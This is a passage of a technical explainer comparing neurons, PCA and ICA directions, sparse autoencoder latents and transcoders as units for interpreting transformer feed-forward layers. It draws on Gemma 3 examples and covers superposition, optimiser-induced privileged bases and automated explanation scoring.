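# Neurons, learned rotations and sparse dictionary latents as units for analysing transformer feed-forward layers

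## The candidate units and where in the layer they are measured

A transformer language model turns each token (a word or a piece of one) into a vector, a list of up to a few thousand numbers, and passes that vector through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which carries information from one token to another, and a feed-forward part, which works on each token's vector separately. The feed-forward part is itself a small neural network. Researchers usually call it the MLP, for multilayer perceptron, and call its hidden values neurons.

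Mechanistic interpretability tries to work out how a trained network gets from its input to its output by examining its internals. To claim that some part of an MLP responds to French text and makes French words more likely, an analyst must first choose what counts as a part. A unit of analysis is a part that the analyst describes and uses in the explanation. The candidates are the neurons, directions that principal component analysis (PCA) or independent component analysis (ICA) finds in the activations, and the latents of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) or a transcoder, two kinds of wide network that an analyst trains on the model's internal vectors.

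Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things, so they are not the obvious choice of unit. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* gives the example of a single neuron in a small language model that is active on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. An explanation that relies on this neuron doesn't show which of the four mattered. One proposed cause is superposition, in which a network stores more features (properties of the input that it represents) than it has dimensions, as overlapping directions. But neurons can also be polysemantic without superposition. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) takes two features, each on its own neuron, and rotates the pair by 45 degrees. Both neurons then respond to both features, but the feature directions are still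 perpendicular, and reversing the rotation fully recovers the original features.

### One token's vector through a gated MLP

The vector that travels up through the layers is the residual stream. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, define it as a running sum, which starts as the token's embedding and grows at every layer:

new residual stream = old residual stream + attention output + MLP output

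Gemma 3 4B, an open model from Google, is the example used here for sizes. Its residual stream has 2,560 dimensions, and each of its 34 layers has 10,240 neurons (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026, *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*).

The older type of MLP has two weight matrices. It multiplies the input by the first, applies a nonlinear function σ to each hidden value separately, and multiplies the result by the second. In *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, Shazeer (2020) proposed versions with a third matrix, building on an earlier design called the gated linear unit. He cut the number of hidden units by a third to keep the parameter count constant. The Gemma, Qwen and Llama families all use gated MLPs.

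Every neuron i in a gated MLP owns three vectors, each as long as the residual stream: a row gateᵢ of the gate projection, a row upᵢ of the up projection and a column downᵢ of the down-projection. Let x be the MLP's input, which is the residual stream after a normalisation step. The layer takes two dot products for each neuron,

gᵢ = gateᵢ · x and uᵢ = upᵢ · x,

and multiplies them after passing the first through the nonlinearity:

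aᵢ = σ(gᵢ) uᵢ

The function σ is SiLU or GELU, depending on the model family. Both are close to zero for clearly negative inputs and close to the identity for large positive ones. So gᵢ decides whether the neuron opens at all, and uᵢ sets the size and the sign. The down-projection then adds up one vector per neuron,

MLP(x) = Σᵢ aᵢ downᵢ,

and the layer adds this sum to the residual stream. Gemma 3 has one more step, a second normalisation between the down-projection and the residual stream.

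This way of writing the layer, as a sum of fixed vectors with input-dependent weights, goes back to *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020), which treats an ungated MLP as a memory. Each hidden unit has a key vector that matches some pattern in the text and a value vector that the layer adds in proportion to the match. The paper conjectured that the value represents the tokens likely to follow the pattern. In a gated MLP, the value is still a single vector, downᵢ, but two vectors together serve as the key.

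An analyst can take measurements at three places along this path:

- The MLP activations are the vector of all the aᵢ, after the nonlinearity and before the down-projection. In Gemma 3 4B it has 10,240 coordinates, and each coordinate is a neuron. Neurons exist only here.
- The MLP output is the vector after the down-projection, with 2,560 coordinates. None of them is a neuron.
- The residual stream also has 2,560 coordinates, and holds the summed output of every layer so far.

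PCA, ICA and SAEs need only a collection of vectors, so an analyst can fit them at any of the three sites. A transcoder is trained to predict the MLP's output from its input. Names for the sites vary between papers. For example, *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (2026) calls the MLP activations "Act" and the MLP output "FC2", and adds a further site, "FC1", for the values gᵢ before the nonlinearity. In a gated layer, FC1 holds only one of the two factors that make up a neuron's activation.

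### Neurons and learned rotations

Neurons require no fitting because the model's training already fixed them. There are as many neurons as the layer is wide, and together they give the MLP output exactly, since the layer computes that output as the sum over aᵢ downᵢ.

PCA replaces the coordinates at a site with new ones, ranked by variance. Let h be a vector measured at the site, d its dimension, μ the mean over many tokens and C the covariance matrix. The first component is the unit vector v that maximises

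vᵀ C v,

the variance of the data along v. The next component maximises the same quantity among directions perpendicular to the first, and so on up to d components. The score of component j on a token is vⱼ · (h − μ). With all d components,

h = μ + Σⱼ [vⱼ · (h − μ)] vⱼ

holds exactly, since nothing has happened except a change of axes. The fit requires only the covariance matrix and its eigenvectors. What PCA optimises has no direct link to meaning: a direction can vary a great deal and still mix many things.

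ICA looks at the shape of the distribution instead of its spread. Liu and Han (2026), in *ICA Lens*, explain the motivation: a direction that corresponds to something specific should be quiet on most tokens and strong on a few, and such a distribution looks unlike the Gaussian bell curve that typical random directions come closer to. The method first centres and whitens the data. Whitening applies a linear map K, giving z = K(h − μ), so that all correlations vanish and every direction has variance one. Variance can no longer separate one direction from another, which is the point. ICA then searches for the rotation W whose coordinates are as non-Gaussian as possible. Liu and Han write the objective as a maximum, over rotations, of

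(1/n) Σₜ Σⱼ G(wⱼ · zₜ),

where t runs over n tokens, wⱼ is row j of W and G is the log-cosh function. The usual reading of this objective is that the average of G should end up far from the value a Gaussian variable would give it.

The reading map R = WK turns a centred vector into component scores, which can be positive or negative. The writing map, the pseudo-inverse of R, turns scores back into a vector. Each component has the same reading and writing direction in PCA, but the two generally differ in ICA, because whitening stretches the space and directions that are perpendicular after whitening need not be perpendicular before it. "Rotation" is therefore a slightly loose word for ICA. Like PCA, ICA gives at most d components, which is the limit that matters most here.

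With a full set of d components, ICA also reproduces its data exactly. Liu and Han scale every vector to length one before fitting, to keep a few very long vectors from dominating, so in their procedure ICA exactly reproduces the scaled vectors. If the fit for a layer doesn't converge, they halve the number of components and try again, and the reconstruction for that layer is then no longer exact.

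### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

If a layer stores more features than it has dimensions, no method with at most d components can give each feature a component of its own. That is the case for an overcomplete dictionary, a set of directions larger than the dimension of the space. A sparse autoencoder learns one by rebuilding a vector h from a wide hidden layer in which few values are active:

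z = ReLU(E h + b)

ĥ = D z + c

ReLU sets negative values to zero. Each entry of z is the activation of one latent. Row i of E is the latent's encoder direction, which determines when it activates, and column i of D is its decoder direction, which it adds to the reconstruction. In the version that Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, trained, D is simply the transpose of E and there is no output bias c. Their loss has two terms,

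‖h − ĥ‖² + α ‖z‖₁,

the first for accuracy and the second, the sum of the absolute activations, for sparsity. The coefficient α sets the exchange rate between them.

Later designs control sparsity differently. A TopK autoencoder keeps the k largest values on each token and zeroes the rest. JumpReLU gives each latent its own learned threshold and penalises the number of active latents directly. The standard measure of sparsity is L0, the mean number of units active on a token. Two dictionaries with very different L0 are not comparable on most other measures, because the task is easier with 150 latents per token than with 50.

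The analyst chooses how many latents an SAE has. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) applied an SAE to a one-layer transformer and, according to Anthropic's summary, decomposed a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 latents. Many papers call these units features. Shi and colleagues prefer the neutral term "latents" because they consider it an open question whether a dictionary's units match the network's features.

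A transcoder has the same architecture and a different target. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, give it the MLP's input x and train it to predict the MLP's output:

z = ReLU(E x + b)

TC(x) = D z + c

loss = ‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² + λ ‖z‖₁

An SAE at the MLP output describes what the layer wrote, but its latents typically combine a great many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity, so tracing a latent back through the layer is laborious. A transcoder replaces the layer's whole computation with a sparse substitute whose encoder directions lie in the MLP's input space and whose decoder directions lie in its output space. An active latent's direct contribution to the input of a latent in a later layer is then its activation times the dot product of its decoder direction with the later latent's encoder direction. That dot product depends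 only on the weights.

Unlike neurons and complete rotations, sparse dictionaries leave a reconstruction error even when all their latents are used. For an SAE this is the gap between ĥ and h, and for a transcoder it is the gap between TC(x) and MLP(x). Each layer and site also needs its own trained dictionary. For Gemma 3 4B, Shabalin and Piotrowski used two ready-made transcoders from Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope 2 collection. Each has about 262,000 latents per layer, roughly 26 times the number of neurons. At a layer two thirds of the way up, their L0 values are 47 and 154.

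### One neuron as two units

A gated neuron's activation can be strongly positive or strongly negative, whereas a plain ReLU neuron's activation is never below zero. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (2025) gives the example of a neuron whose gate vector matches a "review" direction in the residual stream. When that direction is present, the neuron adds either a positive or a negative multiple of it to the stream. A single description of the neuron would have to cover both of these opposite effects.

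Shabalin and Piotrowski therefore count each neuron as two units, one per sign, and work out what each of them reads. When gᵢ is large, σ(gᵢ) is close to gᵢ, so the activation is close to the plain product gᵢuᵢ. Schoolbook algebra turns the product into a difference of squares:

gᵢuᵢ = ¼ [(uᵢ + gᵢ)² − (uᵢ − gᵢ)²]

uᵢ + gᵢ is the dot product of x with upᵢ + gateᵢ, and uᵢ − gᵢ is the dot product of x with upᵢ − gateᵢ. A large positive activation needs a large first square, so x must have a strong component along upᵢ + gateᵢ. A large negative activation needs a large second square, so x must have a strong component along the line of upᵢ − gateᵢ. Since the gate has to be open, that component points towards gateᵢ − upᵢ. If gᵢ = 3 and uᵢ = 3, the activation is about 9 and the neuron adds about nine times its down column. If uᵢ is −3 instead, the neuron subtracts about nine times the same column.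 If uᵢ = 0, it adds nothing, however open the gate is.

Shabalin and Piotrowski derive the same directions from the gradient of the activation, which is approximately uᵢ gateᵢ + gᵢ upᵢ. When gᵢ and uᵢ are of similar size, the gradient points along up + gate or up − gate. They call these two vectors the neuron's effective encoders, with +downᵢ and −downᵢ as the matching decoders. They averaged the gradient direction over strong activations of 300 neurons from three layers of Gemma 3 4B, and it roughly agreed with the effective encoders. They also say the two effective encoders are nearly perpendicular because up and gate are. However, the inner product of the sum and the difference is ‖upᵢ‖² − ‖gateᵢ‖², so the effective encoders are nearly perpendicular only if upᵢ and gateᵢ have similar lengths.

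All of this applies only to strong activations. SiLU and GELU dip slightly below zero for moderately negative inputs, so a neuron can also activate weakly when its gate is nearly shut, which the effective encoders do not describe.

### The MLP as its own narrow transcoder

Splitting each neuron by sign into two units does not change the layer's output. The positive unit of neuron i has activation max(aᵢ, 0) and decoder +downᵢ, and the negative unit has activation max(−aᵢ, 0) and decoder −downᵢ. Their contributions add up to aᵢ downᵢ, the neuron's original contribution. The split gives Gemma 3 4B 20,480 units per layer.

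These units are still dense, in that nearly every neuron has some small nonzero activation on every token. The remedy is to keep only the k units with the largest activations and set the rest to zero:

MLPₖ(x) = Σ aᵢ downᵢ, with the sum over the k neurons whose activations are largest in absolute value

Like a transcoder, the pruned MLP computes from x a wide vector of non-negative activations, most of them zero, and multiplies it by a fixed matrix of decoder directions to estimate the MLP output. Its L0 is k by construction. It is therefore a transcoder with 20,480 units, compared with 262,000 in Gemma Scope 2, and its weights come from the model itself. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (Ye, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025) uses the same idea to apply tests designed for SAEs to neurons, treating neuron activations as feature activations and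 value vectors as feature directions.

Transcoder latents and neurons differ in ways that affect how fair a comparison is. A transcoder latent applies a threshold to one linear reading of x, while a neuron multiplies two readings. The transcoder is also trained to be sparse, so its few active latents can compensate for the inactive ones. The MLP was not trained to work with only k neurons, and the down columns of the remaining neurons are not adjusted when the others are removed. Shabalin and Piotrowski therefore test the pruned MLP both as it stands and with a small trained linear map applied to its output. The second version requires training, so results for "neurons" should be labelled with the version used.

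The analyst also has to choose k and the ranking rule. Shabalin and Piotrowski set k to 32, 64 or 128 and rank neurons within each layer. In some models activations grow by an order of magnitude from early to late layers, so a single cut-off for the whole model would select almost no neurons in the early layers. Ranking by activation alone also ignores the length of a neuron's down column, so a neuron with a modest activation and a long column may be dropped in favour of one that contributes less to the layer's output. Ye and colleagues have a variant that rescales the activations before selection.

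### When a "neuron baseline" contains no neurons

A study that wants to show the worth of learned latents usually compares them with the network's raw coordinates. Whether that comparison tests neurons depends on the site. Coordinate j of the MLP output is

Σᵢ aᵢ downᵢ[j],

a weighted sum over all 10,240 neurons in Gemma 3 4B. There are only 2,560 such sums, so they could not stand for the neurons one by one even in principle. They are also arbitrary in a way that neurons are not, since the nonlinearity acts on each neuron separately and has no such tie to the axes of the output. Arora and colleagues point out that earlier work on circuits had used exactly these output coordinates as its neuron baseline, and they moved the measurement to the MLP activations, which changes how large a circuit comes out.

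Raw coordinates of the residual stream are a step further removed, because each one sums the outputs of every earlier layer. Cunningham and colleagues make their main interpretability comparison in the residual stream, setting SAE latents against the "default basis", random directions, PCA and ICA. They zero the negative values of the default basis and the random directions. They remark that there is little reason to expect features to line up with the residual stream's axes, and they treat MLPs separately in an appendix. A win over the default basis in the main comparison is therefore a win over residual-stream coordinates, and it doesn't show whether SAE latents are more interpretable than neurons.

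The same caution applies to the other candidates. Liu and Han fit ICA to the residual stream, so their components should be compared with residual-stream SAEs. Dunefsky and colleagues had people judge transcoder latents against latents from an SAE trained on the MLP's input, because a transcoder's encoder takes that same input. "The MLP output" can also be ambiguous. The Gemma Scope 2 transcoders predict the vector after Gemma 3's extra normalisation step, so Shabalin and Piotrowski had to divide the decoder directions by the normalisation weights before comparing them with columns of the down-projection matrix.

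In the table below, d is the dimension of the vector at the chosen site, and the counts in brackets are for one layer of Gemma 3 4B.

| Unit | Site | Number of units | Objective | Exact with all units? | What the analyst fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP neuron | MLP activations | One per hidden dimension (10,240) | None | Yes | Nothing |
| Sign-split top-k neuron | MLP activations | Two per neuron (20,480), k active | None; keep the k largest | Only without the top-k cut | Nothing, or a linear correction |
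| PCA component | Any | At most d | Largest variance | Yes, with d components | Mean and covariance |
| ICA component | Any | At most d | Least Gaussian scores after whitening | Yes, with d components | Whitening map and rotation |
| SAE latent | Any | Free choice, usually well above d | Rebuild the vector from few latents | No | Encoder and decoder |
| Transcoder latent | MLP input to MLP output | Free choice (about 262,000 in Gemma Scope 2) | Predict the output from few latents | No | Encoder and decoder |

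## What theory predicts about neurons, rotations and overcomplete dictionaries

An analyst can write the same activation vector in terms of neurons, PCA or ICA components, or dictionary latents, so the vector alone doesn't determine which units to use. Theory helps by showing where a network treats some axes differently from others, and under what conditions each method would find the network's features given unlimited data.

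### Why an elementwise nonlinearity singles out the neurons

A basis, meaning a set of coordinate axes, is privileged when the architecture or the training treats it differently from a rotated version of itself. Take two neurons with a ReLU nonlinearity and the inputs (1, −1). ReLU sets the negative value to zero and returns (1, 0). Now rotate the inputs by 45 degrees before applying ReLU, and undo the rotation afterwards:

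(1, −1) → rotate → (√2, 0) → ReLU → (√2, 0) → rotate back → (1, −1)

The result changes from (1, 0) to (1, −1). ReLU along the rotated axes is a different function, so we can't expect a layer to compute the same thing if we replace its neurons with a rotated set.

A site with only matrix multiplications on either side is different. If a matrix A writes to the site and a matrix B reads from it, the neighbouring weights can absorb any rotation R:

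(B Rᵀ)(R A) x = B A x

The rotated network has different coordinates but exactly the same output. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gives word embeddings as an example of such a non-privileged basis and reserves the word "neuron" for the axes of a privileged one. By this argument, the coordinates of the MLP output and the residual stream should have no special status.

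For ReLU neurons, the neighbouring weights can absorb only two kinds of coordinate change, reordering and multiplication by positive constants. Gated neurons also allow a sign change, because reversing the signs of both upᵢ and downᵢ leaves the neuron's contribution aᵢ downᵢ unchanged. The sign of a gated neuron's activation is therefore a convention.

The neuron basis is privileged because the layer applies its nonlinearity to each neuron separately. The down-projection is linear, so an analyst can rotate the MLP activations and adjust the down-projection to compensate without changing the model's output. But each rotated coordinate is then a mixture of many neurons' outputs. PCA and ICA components of the MLP activations are generally such mixtures, so they correspond less directly to the layer's computation than neurons do, though they are not necessarily less meaningful.

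### Privileged neurons can still be polysemantic

A privileged basis encourages features to align with neurons, but Elhage and colleagues stress that it doesn't guarantee alignment. Superposition works against alignment, and a small example from Shi and colleagues shows why it can be useful. Two independent features each equal 1 on a small share p of tokens and 0 on the rest. A network with a single dimension stores both as h = f₁ − f₂. A decoder that reads the first feature as ReLU(h) and the second as ReLU(−h) is wrong only when both are present. At p = 5%, that happens on one token in 400, and the decoder explains about 95% of the variance of each feature. The best linear decoder explains only half, however rare the features are. Features can therefore share a dimension with little error when they are sparse and a nonlinearity can filter out the interference.

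Elhage and colleagues then studied both pressures in the same layer. They trained toy networks to pass ten features through five hidden ReLU neurons and reconstruct them at the output, with each feature weighted three quarters as heavily in the loss as the one before. For each sparsity level shown, they trained 1,000 networks and kept the one with the lowest loss. When the features were dense, each neuron responded to one feature. As the features became sparser, more neurons responded to several, and some networks contained both kinds of neuron. Even in the polysemantic solutions, each feature typically occupied a particular set of neurons.

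Copying features doesn't require a hidden ReLU, and Elhage and colleagues found that their networks bypassed its nonlinearity where possible, for instance by using biases to keep the neurons in their linear range. They therefore also trained networks to output the absolute value of each feature, which does require the nonlinearity. Features again aligned with the neuron basis, and several neurons jointly computed one output. These networks were tiny and trained on synthetic data, and Elhage and colleagues say it is unclear how much of this carries over to real models.

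Rotated features are one cause of polysemantic neurons without superposition, and incidental polysemanticity is another. Shi and colleagues also review work on this second case, in which a layer has enough dimensions to give every feature its own direction. Random initialisation puts several features on the same neuron, and noise or a training penalty that favours sparsity keeps them there. So finding that unrelated things activate a neuron doesn't show that the layer holds more features than dimensions, or that an analyst needs a dictionary larger than the layer.

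### What PCA and ICA can recover

Suppose that two independent sources, s₁ and s₂, lie along perpendicular axes. Each equals +1 on 5% of tokens, −1 on another 5%, and 0 on the remaining 90%. Each has variance 0.1, and the variance along a direction at angle θ is

0.1 cos²θ + 0.1 sin²θ = 0.1,

whatever θ is. PCA therefore has no basis for preferring the true axes, and sampling noise determines which ones it returns. If the two variances differed, PCA would find the axes. It would still fail if the sources lay along directions that weren't perpendicular, since its own components always are.

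ICA can still tell the axes apart. One measure of the non-Gaussian shape that it looks for is excess kurtosis,

E[s⁴] / E[s²]² − 3,

for a variable with mean zero. It is 0 for a Gaussian and large for a variable that is usually zero and occasionally strong. Each source has excess kurtosis 0.1/0.01 − 3 = 7. At angle θ the value is

7 (cos⁴θ + sin⁴θ),

which is 7 along the true axes and falls to 3.5 at 45 degrees. Searching for the least Gaussian direction therefore recovers the sources, apart from their order, sign and scale. The log-cosh function that Liu and Han use does the same job with less sensitivity to extreme values.

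The classical guarantee that ICA recovers the sources requires them to be independent and at most one of them to be Gaussian. (Rotating two independent Gaussian sources of equal variance leaves their joint distribution unchanged.) Features of text are often not independent. For example, a token inside a Python function is also inside code. ICA still returns directions when the features are dependent, but those directions are not guaranteed to be the features.

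Some evidence suggests that shape is informative in real models. Liu and Han measured it in the residual streams of GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B Base. The decoder directions of public SAEs were much less Gaussian than random directions, even though SAE training doesn't explicitly reward non-Gaussianity. ICA directions were even less Gaussian, which is expected because ICA optimises for it.

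For a given dataset, the top k principal components give the lowest squared reconstruction error of any linear encoder and decoder with k dimensions, a classical result that Magdon-Ismail and Boutsidis (2015) restate in *Optimal Sparse Linear Auto-Encoders and Sparse PCA*. By this measure, PCA must therefore do at least as well as any fixed set of k neurons or ICA components at the same site. The theorem doesn't cover top-k neurons or sparse dictionaries, which choose a different set of k units on each token.

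PCA can also correctly describe what a network stores. In the toy models of Elhage and colleagues, when two features a and b usually occurred together and the network had room for only one, it kept their principal component (a + b)/√2 and dropped the difference. The networks also tended to represent features from the same co-occurring group in nearly perpendicular directions, even when the network as a whole was in superposition. Elhage and colleagues therefore suggest that PCA might be defensible on a narrow subset of the data where only one such group is active.

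Neither method can separate three features spread at 120 degrees in a plane, because each has only two components there. Reading a component's positive and negative values separately does help in the special case where two features point in exactly opposite directions. In h = f₁ − f₂, for example, positive values represent f₁ and negative values represent f₂. Splitting neurons by sign relies on the same observation.

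### What an overcomplete dictionary can recover

Sparse coding handles more features than dimensions by assuming that few are active at once. If the analyst already knows the feature directions, the remaining problem is to work out which features are active in a given vector. Shi and colleagues compare the width a layer needs for this when at most k of n features are active together. A single fixed linear map needs a width that grows almost as k². An algorithm that solves for the active features on each input needs a width of only about k log(n/k), if the directions meet suitable conditions. An SAE's encoder is a linear map followed by a nonlinearity, so neither result establishes how wide a layer must be for an SAE to find the active features.

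Some vectors are ambiguous for any decoder. If the three features at 120 degrees are all equally active, their directions sum to zero, and the resulting vector is identical to that of a token with no active features.

In a trained model the analyst doesn't know the directions, so a dictionary has to learn them as well. Results that guarantee recovery make assumptions about how the data arose, usually that each vector is a sparse combination of fixed directions. Shi and colleagues cite one such guarantee for a variant of the SAE, and an analysis in which the optimal SAE recovers the true features only under strict sparsity conditions. Nobody has shown that the activations of a real language model meet such assumptions.

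In *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries Theory for Interpreting SAE Representations*, Dorrell (2026) derives properties that any optimal dictionary must have under the standard loss of squared error plus an L1 penalty, without making assumptions about the data. Sparse, independent features are stable because when one is off, the others still cover their full range of values. Two features with similar directions are unstable if they are never both off. An optimal dictionary also never contains a latent that is active only when another latent is.

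This last condition rules out a natural way of describing hierarchies. Say that a network represents "base64" (a way of encoding data as text) along a unit vector p, and "ASCII characters in base64" along a perpendicular unit vector c, which is present only when p is. On an ASCII token with both features at strength 1, the activation vector is p + c. Compare two dictionaries of the same size:

- {p, c} uses two latents with activation 1 each, for an L1 cost of 2.
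- {p, (p + c)/√2} uses one latent with activation √2, for an L1 cost of about 1.41.

Both dictionaries reconstruct the token exactly, and they do equally well on tokens where p is present alone. The dictionary with the merged direction has the lower loss, but its general "base64" latent does not activate on ASCII tokens. Researchers call this feature absorption. If the network uses p and c separately, this dictionary describes it incorrectly.

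A wider dictionary doesn't solve the problem. Dorrell shows that in the limit of extreme width, an optimal dictionary gives each ray of data (vectors that point in the same direction) its own latent, which produces very sparse reconstructions but no general concepts. The analysis covers ideal optima, not SAEs with a simple one-step encoder. Dorrell also checked real SAEs, which met the analysis's conditions on their training data but violated them increasingly on datasets less similar to it.

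Even a random complete rotation reconstructs the activations without error. Low error therefore shows that a set of units retains the information in the activations, but not that the units match the features the network uses. Establishing a match requires tests with known features or interventions on the model.

### Privileged coordinates in the residual stream

The rotation argument implies that residual-stream coordinates should be arbitrary, because every layer reads and writes them through a full matrix. Yet Tim Dettmers had found that a few coordinates in large transformers take values up to 20 times larger than any other. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, investigated the cause in a 200-million-parameter model with a 1,280-dimensional residual stream. They counted a coordinate as an outlier dimension if its absolute value ever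 exceeded 6 in a batch of about 131,000 tokens. A typical layer had between 20 and 60 such dimensions.

Elhage and colleagues also measured kurtosis, but they computed it across the coordinates of each token's vector and then averaged over tokens, whereas the ICA example used the kurtosis along one direction across many tokens. If features point in random directions, a vector's coordinates should look like draws from a Gaussian, which has a kurtosis of 3 (an excess kurtosis of 0). The measured values were far higher, and randomly rotating the same vectors brought them almost exactly to 3. Kurtosis above 3 is evidence of a privileged basis, but there can still be a privileged basis when kurtosis is 3.

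Elhage and colleagues tested several possible causes:

- LayerNorm, the normalisation step, subtracts a mean and scales each coordinate separately. They replaced it with a version that is identical in every rotated basis. The heavy tails remained and were, if anything, heavier.
- Finite numerical precision might favour particular axes. They rotated the weights of a trained model, and its loss of about 3.02 nats barely moved.
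- To test precision during training, they inserted fixed random rotations between the residual stream and the layers. One model used the same rotation everywhere, and another used a different rotation for every read and write. Both reached about the same loss as the original, and both had a residual-stream kurtosis close to 3.

The model with one shared rotation still had heavy tails in the coordinates its layers used, about as heavy as the original's. With independent rotations, the tails were small. The outliers therefore seem to build up when many layers use the same coordinates, and a model can perform just as well without them in its residual stream.

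This left the optimiser as the most likely cause. Adam, the usual optimiser for transformers, divides each parameter's update by a running estimate of its gradient size. On the first step, this reduces each gradient entry to roughly its sign. For a gradient of (3, 1), plain gradient descent moves along (3, 1) and Adam moves along (1, 1). Rotating the parameters by 45 degrees turns the gradient into (√2, 2√2). Adam again moves along (1, 1) in the new coordinates, which is the direction (1, 0) in the old ones. Gradient descent moves along the same line in both coordinate systems.

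Singh (2026), in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, proves more generally that an update rule that applies a fixed nonlinear function to each gradient entry separately cannot be equivariant to every rotation. Gradient descent and the newer optimiser Muon are. Singh tested this in attention heads, where rotating the query and key weights together leaves the model unchanged because only their product matters. Under gradient descent, two copies that initially differed only by such a rotation stayed equivalent up to numerical noise. Under Adam, they diverged at the first step, and by the end of training their query–key products differed by 56%.

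Elhage and colleagues tentatively attributed the privileged basis to Adam. Caples and Neuhaus tested this directly in *Adam Optimizer Causes Privileged Basis in Transformer*, training the same 12-million-parameter model on children's stories using either Adam or stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with momentum. Excess kurtosis rose above 100 with Adam and stayed near 0 with SGD, although SGD needed about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss.

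Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *From Attention to Activation*, ran a wider comparison with GPT-2-style models of 130 million parameters. Their optimiser OrthoAdam rotates each gradient by a fixed random matrix, applies Adam, and rotates the update back. They also used softmax-1, a modified softmax that lets an attention head attend to nothing. The table below reports kurtosis, which is 3 for a Gaussian, and perplexity, which is lower when prediction is better.

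| Optimiser | Normalisation | Attention | Kurtosis | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | One shared scale | Softmax-1 | 140.0 | 26.6 |
| RMSProp | One shared scale | Softmax-1 | 70.5 | 27.4 |
| SGD with momentum, 8 times longer | One shared scale | Softmax-1 | 5.0 | 25.3 |
| SGD without momentum, 8 times longer | One shared scale | Softmax-1 | 3.2 | 33.4 |
| OrthoAdam | One shared scale | Softmax-1 | 3.0 | 26.8 |
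| OrthoAdam | LayerNorm | Softmax-1 | 188.4 | 26.6 |
| OrthoAdam | One shared scale | Standard softmax | 323.0 | 27.3 |

The first five rows support the explanation based on Adam, but the last two complicate it, because ordinary LayerNorm or standard softmax brought the outliers back even with OrthoAdam. Elhage and colleagues had shown that removing LayerNorm's dependence on the axes wasn't enough to remove the outliers, and Kaul and colleagues' comparison suggests that removing Adam's dependence on them isn't always enough either. With both changes, Kaul and colleagues' largest model, at 1.4 billion parameters, also had a kurtosis of about 3, compared with 352 for the standard version on tokens after the first.

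*Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Neural Network Training* (2024) also found large outliers at 7 billion parameters, using its own version of the kurtosis measure. Average kurtosis exceeded 600 in a standard model trained with AdamW, a common variant of Adam. Raising the small constant in AdamW's denominator, which makes the updates less adaptive, cut peak kurtosis to below 10 but slowed training. A redesigned transformer block also kept the peak below 10, with no loss of performance.

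Residual-stream coordinates can thus be privileged without any elementwise nonlinearity at that site, but they need not be interpretable. Kaul and colleagues observed that the same coordinates were outliers whatever the input, and suspect these coordinates don't correspond to any meaningful feature. Raw residual-stream coordinates and a random rotation of them are therefore different baselines and may score differently.

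### What to expect from the tests

If most important features each have their own neuron, descriptions of neurons should predict the neurons' activations about as well as descriptions of latents predict the latents' activations, and much better than descriptions of randomly rotated MLP activations predict theirs. A small set of neurons should account for a behaviour. ICA fitted to the MLP activations should return directions close to the neuron axes, and transcoders should learn many latents that match single neurons.

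If a layer instead stores no more features than it has dimensions, but in directions unrelated to its neurons, ICA should clearly beat neurons and come close to an SAE at the same site. Making the SAE wider should then help little, except by splitting features it has already found.

If features are in superposition, overcomplete dictionaries should outperform both neurons and ICA. Each feature would be spread over several neurons, so circuits should need many neurons but few latents, and k latents should approximate the layer better than k neurons. This advantage should also depend on training the dictionary. If a dictionary with random directions scores as well as a trained one on a test, that test provides little evidence that the trained dictionary has found the network's features.

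These possibilities can coexist in one layer, as they did in the toy networks with both monosemantic and polysemantic neurons. Some latents should then match single neurons while others combine several, and an average score over all units would hide the difference.

Comparing latents with neurons is also more informative for transcoders than for SAEs trained on MLP activations. Each input coordinate of such an SAE is a neuron, so training it with Adam could push its latents towards neuron axes. A transcoder's encoder and decoder directions are in the coordinates of the MLP's input and output, where a neuron's weight vectors generally don't lie along any axis. Adam's bias towards coordinate axes therefore can't easily explain a match between transcoder latents and neurons.

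## Evidence from automated explanation scores

An MLP layer can have thousands of neurons, and its dictionary can have hundreds of thousands of latents, too many to read through by hand. In 2023, OpenAI researchers had GPT-4 write short descriptions of neurons in GPT-2, then measured how well the descriptions predicted the neurons' activations. According to Shabalin and Piotrowski, scores of this kind are a large part of why researchers moved from neurons to learned dictionaries.

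### From examples to a score

Researchers first run the model over a large body of text and record where each unit is active. A language model called the explainer sees some of the passages that activate a unit and writes a description of it. A second language model, the scorer, then uses the description to make predictions about new passages. There are three common versions:

- In simulation, the scorer predicts how active the unit is on every token. The score is the correlation between the predicted and the true activations.
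- In detection, the scorer reads whole passages and decides whether the unit is active anywhere in each one.
- In fuzzing, the passages have some tokens marked, and the scorer decides whether the marks are on the tokens that activate the unit.

Other tests need no description. In sorting, a judge model receives a set of activating passages for each of two units and assigns a new passage to one of the units. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) uses intruder detection, in which the judge must identify the one passage among five that does not activate the unit.

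Cunningham and colleagues scored descriptions by simulation, using a 64-token fragment from each of 50,000 lines of web text. They rescaled each unit's activations to whole numbers from 0 to 10. GPT-4 wrote each unit's description from five of the 20 fragments with the strongest activations. GPT-3.5 then used the description to predict activations on five other strongly activating fragments and five random ones, 640 tokens in all. The first five latents in one of their dictionaries scored 0.33, −0.11, 0.55, 0.57 and 0.19. The description of the latent that scored 0.55 was about the letter W and words that begin with it, while the description of the one that scored −0.11 was vague and about actions.

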